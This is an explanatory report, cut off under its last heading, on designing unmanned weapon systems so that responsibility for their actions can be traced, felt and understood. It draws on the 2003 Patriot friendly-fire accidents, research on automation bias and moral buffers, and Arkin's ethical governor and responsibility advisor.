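# Designing unmanned systems so that responsibility can be traced and operators feel and understand it

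## What the design standard asks for

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. People steer or supervise it remotely, and some of its functions run automatically. Armed drones are the best-known military example, but civilian drones, remotely supervised cars and crewless ships raise some of the same problems. When such a system kills the wrong person, it can be hard to establish who should answer for it, because several people and a good deal of software were involved between the first decision and the death. In 2008 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that designers should help solve this problem by building these systems so that other people can tell who is responsible for what the system does, and so that those who are responsible feel that responsibility and know exactly what they answer for.

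Two accidents in the Iraq war of 2003 give an idea of how much that is to ask.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a truck-mounted shelter oversees the firing of interceptor missiles. The crew sits fairly close to its launchers, unlike a drone's operators, but the division of labour between software and people is similar. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

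Late on 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed the pilot and the navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

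On 2 April Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then, Hawley writes, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that automatic mode could stay on without firing anything. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

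Accounts of the second accident disagree about whether the launch was intended. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the finding of US Central Command, which ran the war, that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, each grew more confident because the others agreed, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched. In Hawley's account, the man who gave the decisive order did not mean to fire.

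The time limit often quoted with this story is also questionable. The engineer Mary Cummings (2006) wrote in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer, and she misdated the war to 2004. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and launched the missile themselves. Ten seconds leaves little time to think, but the inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

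Nationwide News' *Patriot battery chief apologises for fatal blunder* (2003) reported that a lieutenant pressed the button to launch the missile at the Tornado, and that the colonel in charge of the batteries defending Kuwait went to the Tornado's base to apologise in person. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline. For the F/A-18, Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley's account and the announcement can both be true, since commanders need not follow a board's recommendation.

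It is harder to say who felt responsible. The colonel's apology shows that he accepted an obligation on behalf of his unit, but it doesn't show what the lieutenant felt. The tactical director plainly didn't know what he was answerable for, because he either never knew or had forgotten that his order would work as an order to fire. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

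### Sparrow's three demands

Sparrow set out his standard in *Building a Better WarBot*, a paper for engineers of military robots published online in December 2008 and in print in 2009. He wrote that good design lets us identify those responsible for the consequences of a system's operation and ensures that these people "feel responsible—and know precisely what they are responsible for." The rest of this report uses a separate term for each of these three demands. A system and the organisation around it have *traceability* if others can find who is responsible for an outcome and for which part of it. *Felt responsibility* is a person's sense that the outcome is theirs to answer for. *Understood responsibility* is a person's correct knowledge of which decisions and outcomes they answer for, and which they do not.

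A system can keep good track of people without keeping them conscientious, as some invented cases show.

An officer supervises four drones and approves strikes that the software proposes. The system logs each approval with her name and the time, so after a bad strike, investigators find her within the hour. She is puzzled to hear from them because she thinks the computer picked the target and she passed it along. Nobody told her that pressing "approve" meant vouching that she had checked the house for civilians. Investigators can easily trace the strike to her, but she doesn't feel responsible or know what she was responsible for.

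A remote pilot loses the link to his aircraft, which comes down on a farm and kills a labourer. Once the link was lost, nothing he did at the controls could have helped, but he lies awake for months, sure he could have saved the man by reacting faster. He was responsible instead for his decision, an hour earlier, to fly over houses with a storm coming, though this has never occurred to him. No record of that decision survives, so nobody else will raise it either.

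A contract programmer lowered the threshold at which a sentry robot treats a moving shape as an armed person. His case meets only one of the three demands. He understands his responsibility, because he knows exactly what he changed and that the choice was his alone. But his team shares one login, so no investigator could trace the change to him, and he has not given it a second thought, so he does not feel responsible for it.

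Sparrow worried that operators could feel too much responsibility as well as too little. The pilot's case is an example of feeling too much, and it is the one that readers of the standard most easily miss. In a separate discussion of psychological stress, he argued that the worst systems for operators are those that make them feel they could have changed an outcome when they could not. Many unmanned systems can do far less than their reputation suggests, so he thought it crucial that operators have a realistic idea of what their machine can do. He admitted that these remarks were partly speculative, since unclassified research on military operators was hard to find.

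Under the standard's wording, whoever is responsible should feel responsible. That may be the operator, but it may equally be the programmer, or the general who sent the system into a town it could not cope with. A designer who makes the operator feel fully responsible for every death has not met the standard if the operator decided very little.

Sparrow's case for making operators feel and understand their responsibility starts from what Cummings calls a "moral buffer", an interface or automated process that lets users distance themselves morally from what they do. He feared that operators would behave worse if they could tell themselves that the machine decided. The argument for traceability is different.

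### The chain from consequence to person

That argument rests on the law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern how the parties to a war may fight. The law requires attackers to distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones and to keep their use of force in proportion to the military end. These rules do little good if nobody can find the person who broke them. Sparrow therefore holds that applying the law to unmanned systems requires a clear chain between each consequence of their use and the person responsible for it, so that others can criticise, discipline or prosecute that person where necessary.

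This is convincing for war crimes, but less so as a reason to trace *every* consequence, as Sparrow asks. Shooting down an ally's aircraft by mistake is ordinarily a matter for accident inquiries and military discipline, not a breach of the law of armed conflict. For cases like that, Sparrow argues that good project management requires being able to find whoever was in charge of the part of a complex system that failed. This humbler reason may matter more in practice, since failures of design and organisation will surely outnumber prosecutions.

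Sparrow draws three consequences for engineers. One is that if a design error leads to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops, the designers are partly responsible. He hopes that knowing this will make them diligent. The Tornado case shows how this could apply. Somebody, presumably in peacetime, chose the criteria the Patriot computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. They were drawn from the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them during an ordinary descent towards an airfield. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

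Engineers and their managers should also organise the work so that someone is responsible for each distinct function of the system, and someone for the system as a whole. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that the Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the operators to handle the rest. During design and testing, they gave little explicit attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how to train anyone for them. It is hard to hold operators responsible for tasks that nobody has defined. Sparrow expects allocating responsibility to become especially demanding for weapons with a fully autonomous mode, where the commanding officer, the designers or both might have to answer for what the machine does. The dispute over the "responsibility gap" is about whether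 anyone could fairly be held responsible in such cases.

Finally, the system has to sustain the chain of responsibility while it operates. Sparrow takes this to require reliable communications with the operators and equipment that records telemetry, the running data on what the machine is doing. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked reliable communications. Its own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents and concluded that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure.

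### Four senses of "responsible"

Sparrow does not separate the meanings of "responsible", and much of the later disagreement about his standard depends on which meaning is used. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difference in the 1960s with a sea captain who is responsible for the safety of his ship, gets drunk, and is then responsible for its loss. The first use refers to a duty and the second to a cause.

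*Causal responsibility* is how far a person's actions contributed to an outcome. The lieutenant who pressed the button has a large share of the causal responsibility for shooting down the Tornado, but so do the people who wrote the classification criteria and those who planned a route home through the Patriots' field of fire. Causal responsibility does not by itself imply blame. *Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a post. The colonel who apologised had not fired anything, but he was the right person to apologise because he commanded the batteries. *Liability* means being legally bound to accept punishment or pay compensation. A company can be liable for what its driver did even if its managers did nothing wrong, and the Patriot inquiries show that people can cause deaths and face no penalty.

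A person is *morally responsible* for something if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, and both go back to Aristotle, who thought that people have an excuse for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance. The control condition is that the person had some real power over what happened. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or were at least in a position to know, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Being in a position to know is enough because ignorance is sometimes a person's own fault, as when a driver doesn't see a cyclist because he never looked in the mirror.

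By these tests, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado does not seem blameworthy, and Central Command's finding of no negligence looks right. The crew had some control, since they had about a minute in which they could have held their fire. But they lacked knowledge, through no fault of their own. The display indicated a missile, the aircraft did not answer the query, and the weak radio link cut them off from the wider picture of the airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They did ask the one question that their procedures called for.

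The tactical director's responsibility in the F/A-18 case is less clear. He had the power to cause the launch, and his order did so, but he did not know that he was using that power. Whether that excuses him depends on whether he ought to have known. The Army board thought that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias, arguing that the crews did what their training and their commanders had encouraged them to do. The published record cannot settle the dispute because Central Command's summary did not say which procedures the soldiers broke. Even a complete log of who ordered what, and when, would not have settled it, because the log would not show whether a reasonable officer in his position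 would have understood what the order did.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result.

The problem has a mild and a severe form. In the mild form, someone is to blame, but outsiders cannot find out who because the records are poor or the organisation is opaque. Better traceability fixes this. In the severe form, investigators know what everyone did, but no one person had enough control and knowledge to deserve much blame.

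The Tornado case comes close to the severe form. The British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries, and it listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, the fault in the aircraft's IFF and the planning of routes through the airspace. Ivor Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. A careful reader of the summary learns a good deal about why the Tornado was lost but cannot name one individual who should have acted differently. This is partly because accident inquiries are meant to prevent the next accident and usually avoid apportioning blame. Sparrow's demand for a chain that ends in a person goes well beyond what even a competent inquiry of this kind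 delivers.

Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much. He traces their failings to decisions made years earlier by concept developers, software engineers, writers of procedures, trainers and commanders. In 1992 he had written an unpublished paper on the hazards of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley has a stake in this account, but tests before the war had also shown that the system misclassified aircraft. If he is right, finding one guilty person would not solve the problem, because some people had the relevant knowledge, others had the power to act on it, and the lieutenant at the console had neither in full.

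A drone strike divides the work among even more people. Practice varies between countries and missions, but US Air Force strikes with the Predator and Reaper have typically worked roughly as follows. A pilot flies the aircraft by satellite link, often from another continent, and releases the weapon. A sensor operator sits next to the pilot, aims the cameras and, for a laser-guided missile, holds the laser on the target until impact. A mission intelligence coordinator passes messages between them and analysts at another base, who watch the same video and report what they think they see. If the strike supports troops on the ground, a ground commander decides whether to attack, and a controller working with the troops clears the aircraft to do so on the commander's authority. Planned strikes on particular individuals need approval from higher up. A military lawyer advises the commander on whether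 the attack would be lawful but does not make the decision. A separate crew nearer the war handles take-off and landing. The strike also depends on mechanics, the officials who wrote the requirements and accepted the finished product, and the companies whose software steers the aircraft, compresses the video and tracks whatever the sensor operator has selected.

Suppose the missile kills a family in a van. The sensor operator guided it there on the pilot's instruction, and the commander had cleared the pilot to fire. The commander gave clearance because the analysts had reported armed men, and the lawyer found the attack lawful based on the same report. The analysts had seen blurred figures on a compressed video feed and passed on their best guess, but the word "possibly" was dropped as the report was relayed. Each of them can give a truthful account in which someone else is responsible.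 Role responsibility is fairly easy to assign because the decision was part of the commander's job, but moral responsibility is harder because what the commander knew depended on four or five other people and on the quality of the video.

The software makers are the easiest to leave out because they are furthest from the event in both time and distance. In a study of military accidents involving software, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that human error played a part but that the way the systems were developed "set end-users up to fail." *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues similarly that once a newer weapon is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. If this is even partly true, a chain of responsibility that runs only from the van to the commander is too short. It would also have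 to reach the engineer who decided how much detail the video could lose before anyone noticed. That engineer may have moved to another company years before the strike, without ever learning what the analysts were using the picture for.

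## The view that the interface should convey what is at stake

When engineers decide how much detail a video feed can lose, they also decide, perhaps without realising it, how much a drone operator will know about the people on the screen. A soldier at a checkpoint can look again, shout a question or ask the neighbours, but the operator has little besides the interface. Sparrow points out that the interface is operators' main source of information for life-and-death decisions and their means of carrying them out, so its design is bound to affect what they do. Even designers who give no thought to ethics will influence whether a strike looks like killing particular people or like clearing an item from a queue.

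Sparrow and Cummings therefore want interfaces that lead operators to treat a decision to use force as their own. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2009) wants the same in *Modeling the Moral User*. All three focus on whether operators feel and understand their responsibility, and offer less on how to trace it.

### How a moral buffer forms

Cummings gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong, starting with distance. When she wrote, the US military had recently used missiles in Iraq with a range of over 1,000 miles, and it was developing weapons that operators could redirect in flight within minutes. Physical distance keeps the operator away from the wreckage. On emotional distance, she cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who thought that a video screen or thermal sight makes killing easier by acting as a psychological barrier. She also relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience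 experiments of the 1960s, in which people were more willing to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone they could not see.

Operators then come to treat the computer as an authority. A program that recommends targets has to be right most of the time to stay in use, and busy people stop checking recommendations that are usually right. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. Cummings worries about the errors this causes, and also about its effect on the officers who use these weapons. They have the authority to decide, but if they defer to the software, they can end up thinking like subordinates following orders.

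Users most readily begin to ascribe agency to a computer when its automation does a great deal without human intervention and gives them little feedback. Cummings mentions airline pilots who ask about their flight computer, "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" Technical knowledge may do little to prevent this. She cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

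By this stage the operator can blame the computer. When a strike goes wrong, "the computer decided" may be a sincere description of how it felt. Cummings adds that automation can confine people to one small part of a mission, so that they have little idea what their own actions contribute to it. The officer who thought she had only passed the computer's choice along could have come to believe this without lying to herself.

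A moral buffer differs from moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura. People disengage morally when they switch off their self-censure in order to do something they would normally condemn. A gunner with only a rifle can do this by persuading himself that the villagers are vermin. A buffer is a thing or a procedure, such as a screen that lists a house as "target 14" and recommends a strike, and it exists whether or not a particular operator uses it to disengage. The distinction matters to engineers because they can redesign a screen but can do little about how an operator regards the people he targets. Cummings thinks that buffers can be conduits for moral disengagement, but she doesn't always keep the two separate. She counts the military phrase "distant punishment" as moral buffering, though it is a euphemism, and Bandura lists euphemism among the ways people disengage.

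### A warship, a hospital and a cartoon dog

Some examples in Cummings's paper are much stronger than others. In 1988 the US Navy warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. By her account, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software and blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. The controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast a target's altitude was changing, so during combat they had to work it out from readings taken at different times, in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator.

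This is weak evidence of a moral buffer. The controllers believed something false, and nothing in her description suggests that they felt detached or left the decision to the computer. A rate-of-climb figure might have saved the airliner by correcting their belief rather than by making them more conscientious. The case does support the simpler claim that operators cannot properly answer for a decision if the screen leaves out the fact on which it depends. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was in much the same position.

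APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a program hospitals use to judge when an illness is so advanced that treatment would be futile, fits the account better. Cummings reports that its designers recommend it only for consultation, and that its reputation rests on predictions about groups of patients, not individuals. She describes how overworked staff who find its predictions consistently accurate could nonetheless come to follow its advice as a rule of thumb, and then by default. A doctor who withdraws life support could then tell herself that the computer made the decision, although nobody gave it that power.

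This is plausible, but Cummings presents it as a possibility and cites no doctor who used the excuse. The doctor may be standing beside the bed, so her buffer comes from automation, not distance. An artillery crew in 1916 was miles from its targets but had no computer to blame. A remedy for the buffer created by distance may therefore do nothing about the one created by automation, and vice versa.

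The cartoon dog is the most minor of the examples. It represented the help feature in a program for planning missile missions, and Cummings thinks that such a cheerful figure could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She considers the objection that a friendly interface relieves the stress of the job, and answers that making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to relieve it. She may be right, but she offers no evidence that the dog changed planners' choices, and a help icon probably had little effect on people who used the program every day.

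### What designers should build

Sparrow turns the diagnosis into a list of features, and he thinks the most important are the sensors and the information they provide. Sensors should let operators identify a target reliably and see what happens to it afterwards, so that they are vividly aware of what is at stake and learn to decide well. A drone that left as soon as its missile hit would not meet this requirement, however good its cameras were. He admits that remote systems may not be able to convey everything of moral and emotional importance in combat, and that no interface will stop an operator who is determined to use the weapon unethically.

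In Sparrow's view, the interface should also help operators know who the target is, including the person's identity, intentions and history, as well as where they are and what they are doing. A man with an AK-47 may be an insurgent, or he may live in a place where men carry rifles. Operators cannot tell which is true from camera footage, so they would need access to reports from human sources and to other networks.

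Operators also need options short of lethal force. Sparrow suggests that ground robots in cities should be able to communicate with the people around them, and that designers should consider fitting the robots with weapons that are less likely to kill. If a robot can only shoot, its operator must either kill a man who keeps walking towards a checkpoint or let him approach. If the robot also has a loudspeaker, the operator can first tell him to stop.

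Sparrow is uneasy about interfaces that resemble video game controls. He cites reports that designers had modelled control units on PlayStation and Game Boy controllers because recruits already knew how to use them, and he quotes a trainer of Predator pilots who had to impress on them that "They're killing people." His worry is understandable, but the shape of the controller may have little effect on whether operators grasp this, and a familiar controller reduces mistakes.

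Sparrow also considers posting operators nearer the theatre of war, where they would have some experience of the local culture and some contact with the people whose lives they affect. This would put them at greater risk and cost more in transport and supplies. He says the choice depends on the system, its role and the intensity of the conflict.

Cummings's own proposals focus more on how to divide the work. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and she suspects that they can also pass responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group. She therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. She also argues for leaving people more of the work, even if this is somewhat less efficient, because it keeps them thinking about the decision.

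Involving fewer people also leaves fewer who can object. If the military took the lawyer and the analysts out of a drone strike, the commander could no longer shift responsibility onto them, but would also have nobody to point out that there are children in the van. The proposal makes more sense for people who only countersign than for people who contribute their own knowledge.

Asaro would start with the person who has to decide. In an interview published as *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, he contrasts his approach with two others. One is Cummings's "value-centered design", in which engineers agree on values, such as limiting civilian deaths, and use them to compare designs. The other is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that stops a robot if it is about to break the laws of war or its rules of engagement. Asaro objects that both treat values as black boxes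 and leave out human deliberation. If a gun cannot be fired at innocent people, its owner is less likely to shoot them, but Asaro doubts that the owner is any more ethical. The criticism seems fairer to Arkin than to Cummings, who uses values to choose between designs and does not expect a machine to apply them.

Asaro proposed instead to study how people actually make lethal decisions, including what information they use and how emotion, empathy and stress affect them, and to design for that. He admitted that these things were not well understood, and Sparrow's list also consists of reasonable guesses. But some of Asaro's proposals are concrete enough to build. He wants the system to filter and organise information when there is too much of it, and to show how and when someone obtained a report and how reliable it is when operators don't know how far to trust it. Such a system would have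 kept the word "possibly" in the analysts' report about the family in the van when it reached the commander.

Asaro also suggests using Arkin's governor to issue warnings that a person must override to proceed. An operator who overrides a warning about children in the building cannot later claim that she had no idea, and she will find it hard to tell herself that the machine decided, since she went against it. But if the warning appears ten times a shift, she will soon dismiss it without reading it.

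### Deliberate friction

Better information won't help operators who already have it and follow the computer anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which people fail to consult contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and still defer to the computer. They imagine a radiologist who notices that a lung nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient has smoked heavily, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software has classified it as benign. Sparrow's sensors and Asaro's reliability labels would not help this radiologist, because they supply missing information and he already has the evidence he needs. Explaining the computer's advice may not help him either. Jovchevski and colleagues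 cite research in which explanations did not consistently make people less willing to accept wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more willing.

They propose friction instead, meaning features that make people stop and think before they act on a computer's output. A *reflection machine*, for example, is software that asks the operator questions and leaves the operator to answer them. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from work on medical decisions, where the program might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, what else could explain the findings, and what the system may have overlooked about the patient. In a drone control station, it might ask what besides an ambush could bring six men to a roadside at dusk.

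A *defeater* is a signal built into the system that gives the operator a reason to doubt the system's output. An undercutting defeater concerns the reliability of the data, for example a notice that the picture is four hours old. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, for example that the suspicious vehicle has stopped at a school every morning this week. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the contrary evidence to the operator, who may still accept the system's output, but only after weighing that evidence.

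Jovchevski and colleagues concede that answering the questions may become a formality, and that too many defeaters will either overload operators or teach them to ignore the signals. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the substance of the operator's answers. They also argue that a reflection machine is unlikely to become a new authority, because it asks questions and does not state facts. But by their own description, it may also highlight inconsistencies in the data, and an operator who sees that it has found none could well feel entitled to relax.

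Some organisations already have plenty of friction in the wrong place. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that having to write a lengthy justification for departing from the computer's recommendation makes disagreement burdensome, so operators grow less willing to disagree. Dropping this rule, or demanding the same justification from those who agree, might do more good than installing a reflection machine.

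### Calm operators and urgent missions

Distance may also make operators less likely to commit war crimes, since fear, anger and hatred play a part in those crimes and people who are in no danger themselves have less reason to feel them. Sparrow calls this an open question, but replies that operators have strong feelings anyway. He quotes one who described a powerful anger when American troops came under fire, and a major whose heart was pumping as his crew destroyed a truck thousands of miles away. Sparrow argues that compassion and respect are less likely to develop at that distance, because operators have no human relations with the people they watch.

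The evidence is a handful of press interviews, which Sparrow himself calls anecdotal. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. The major said that the strike felt as real as if he had been in the cockpit, and if that is typical, the screen does little to distance operators from what they are doing. Both ideas can be true if the realism is one-sided. Operators may hear their own troops on the radio but see the people they might kill only as silent figures on a video feed. In that case, designers should worry less about how real the picture seems and more about whose situation it conveys.

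The objection is strongest against posting operators nearer the fighting, since that would bring back some of the danger. It is weak against better sensors or fuller information about targets, which a calm operator can use at least as well as a frightened one. Because waiting does not endanger remote operators, Sparrow thinks they should err on the side of caution and that designers can add checks that would be impractical for soldiers on the battlefield. Such checks would also have been impractical for the Patriot crew.

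However, delay can endanger other people, such as a platoon that remains under fire while a drone operator answers questions. Sparrow accepts that many missions will remain time-critical for this reason, and Jovchevski and colleagues recommend friction only for tasks without severe time pressure. They say that a reflection machine needs at least a little time to spare.

Operators' time to decide varies greatly. A crew that has watched a house for three days has time for an hour of awkward questions. The Patriot crew had a minute, which was too short for a dialogue but long enough to read one line saying that the object on the display could also be an aircraft coming in to land. The software, with its loose criteria, might not have been able to produce that line. Sometimes the organisation causes the shortage of time. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators have no reasonable chance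 to verify what the computer proposes, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

When a mission really is urgent, much of the thinking has to happen earlier. Jovchevski and colleagues point to military research that assigns moral decisions to particular phases of an operation, some of them before it begins, so that people with the authority, expertise and time can make them. For example, a commander can decide on Monday what evidence would justify firing on a van near the market on Thursday, and who will answer for it if the evidence is wrong.

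## The view that responsibility should be assigned and accepted before use

Some engineers and officials think that before every mission, organisations should name the people who will answer for an unmanned system's mistakes and, ideally, have them accept that responsibility. They think investigators struggle to trace a death to a person largely because nobody decided in advance who would be responsible.

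This view has a good deal of merit because people can accept responsibility before they know whose part will matter. After a bad strike, everyone involved has a reason to describe their own part as small. The Army board and John Hawley disagreed about the tactical director in the F/A-18 case partly because the board judged him after a pilot had died. Suppose his unit had agreed before the war that anyone ordering launchers to ready must first check their firing mode. The board would have had a simpler question to answer, and he might have checked the mode.

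Agreeing on responsibility before use also lets the people who will be held responsible know what they are accepting. The officer who thought she had only passed along the computer's choice would have learned that pressing "approve" meant vouching that no civilians were present. She could then have asked for a better camera or refused to supervise four drones at once.

The view also offers a reply to the responsibility gap. In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that nobody could justly answer for what a fully autonomous weapon does, since the commander would take the blame for the machine's choices. But people do take on responsibility for things they don't control. A guarantor repays a loan that someone else spent, and a ship's captain answers for the helmsman's mistake even if the captain was asleep. This seems fair as long as they knew what they were taking on.

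### The responsibility advisor

The fullest design for putting this into practice is the "responsibility advisor" that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), a program for people who deploy robots that can fire without human approval. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, but they think the problem can be solved if responsibility is explicitly assigned at every step of deployment. They add that expecting the advisor to solve all of it would be naïve.

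The advisor works with Arkin's ethical governor, which applies two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and rarely change, so operators learn them in training. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission and specify what the robot must attack. The robot may fire only if an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. Arkin and colleagues think this makes responsibility easier to assign, because someone must have written down beforehand that the robot had to attack that kind of target.

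An operator using the prototype goes through five steps. The operator first enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, which the program checks against a server standing in for the military's information network. The operator then chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can read its history or rehearse it in simulation. In the third step, the screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the operator accepts each with a click. Related cases from the news follow, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a rating of its relevance. The fourth step repeats this for prohibitions, but only those that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

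The order of the third step is odd because the related cases, which are meant to help the operator understand an obligation, appear one screen after the operator accepts it. An operator who learned from a case that an obligation was more dangerous than it looked would already have agreed to it, but could still refuse to type their name at the end.

The full design requires more than the prototype provides. The operator should be able to find out how the system establishes that an attack is militarily necessary, how it identifies combatants and how it will keep its response proportionate to the threat. The operator should also read what expert ethicists thought of similar past missions. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code are also responsible for them, and a developer must accept responsibility for the wording of each rule before anyone uses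 it in the field. This would extend the chain of responsibility back to people like the contract programmer who changed the sentry robot's threshold, but none of the five steps is for them.

Arkin and colleagues also reply to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that operators cannot fairly answer for a machine that keeps learning, because they can no longer predict its behavior. Arkin and colleagues would keep such learning out of the ethical parts of the software. One component may adjust the rules, but only in ways a person can read and never during a mission, and the operator must receive an explanation before the next mission.

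This is a good answer as far as the rules themselves go, but how well the rules work depends on how well the software perceives the world. An operator can read and accept a rule against firing near a shrine without knowing whether the robot can recognise a shrine. The crew that shot down the Tornado likewise knew the rule about anti-radiation missiles, but not how easily a landing aircraft could pass for one.

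### Forcing the system to fire and making it stop

The operator and the governor will sometimes disagree. The governor sets a variable called permission to fire, and the operator can reverse it, which gives four possible cases.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The system holds its fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator makes the system fire against its ethical rules |
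| May fire | No | Can fire | The system is obliged to fire |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator takes away permission |

Arkin and colleagues make it much harder to force the system to fire than to stop it. An operator who wants to force it sees every prohibition that the attack would break, with an explanation, and must check each one off. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations, though sharing the decision may make each of them feel less responsible. The system logs the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode the governor accept all responsibility for what it does. Arkin and colleagues hope that operators will think hard if they know a lawyer will hear about the override immediately.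 They add that it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system can only err by not firing.

One person at the console can stop the system without first reading an explanation, but the operator should still see which obligations the robot will then fail to meet. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than firing, because an operator can usually reverse a mistaken stop but never a mistaken shot, though a platoon waiting for support may disagree.

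The table follows the logical rule called "exclusive or", so an override always reverses the governor's setting, and an override meant to stop an attack can end up permitting it. Suppose an operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and the governor then withdraws permission because a bus has pulled up beside the target. If the override is still on, the second row of the table applies and the weapon can fire. Elsewhere in the paper, Arkin and colleagues describe the emergency stop as simply setting permission to "false", which avoids the problem, and the two-person rule should also catch it. Even so, Lieutenant White died after an order whose effect depended on the mode the launchers were in, which is a reason to give "stop" and "fire" separate controls.

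### A test with no operators

Arkin and colleagues tried the prototype on two missions modelled on real events. The first was based on a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The advisor correctly displayed both an obligation to fire on the fighters and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property. The second was based on video of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and the laws of war.

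An experimenter played the user in both. The test therefore showed that the program displays the right rules, but it did not measure whether real operators would understand them, feel more responsible or behave better. Arkin and colleagues announced experiments to test whether advised users would follow the laws of war more often than unadvised ones, but they do not seem to have published any results.

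Ignorance of the rules was also probably not the problem in either case. The officers in 2006 held their fire without an advisor, and the Apache pilot presumably knew that he was not supposed to kill a wounded man who could no longer fight. If his instruction came from his superior, the two people needed to authorise an override had already agreed to fire. The message to the lawyers might have made those two people hesitate, so it seems a more promising part of the design than the screens of text.

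### Rules that say who answers

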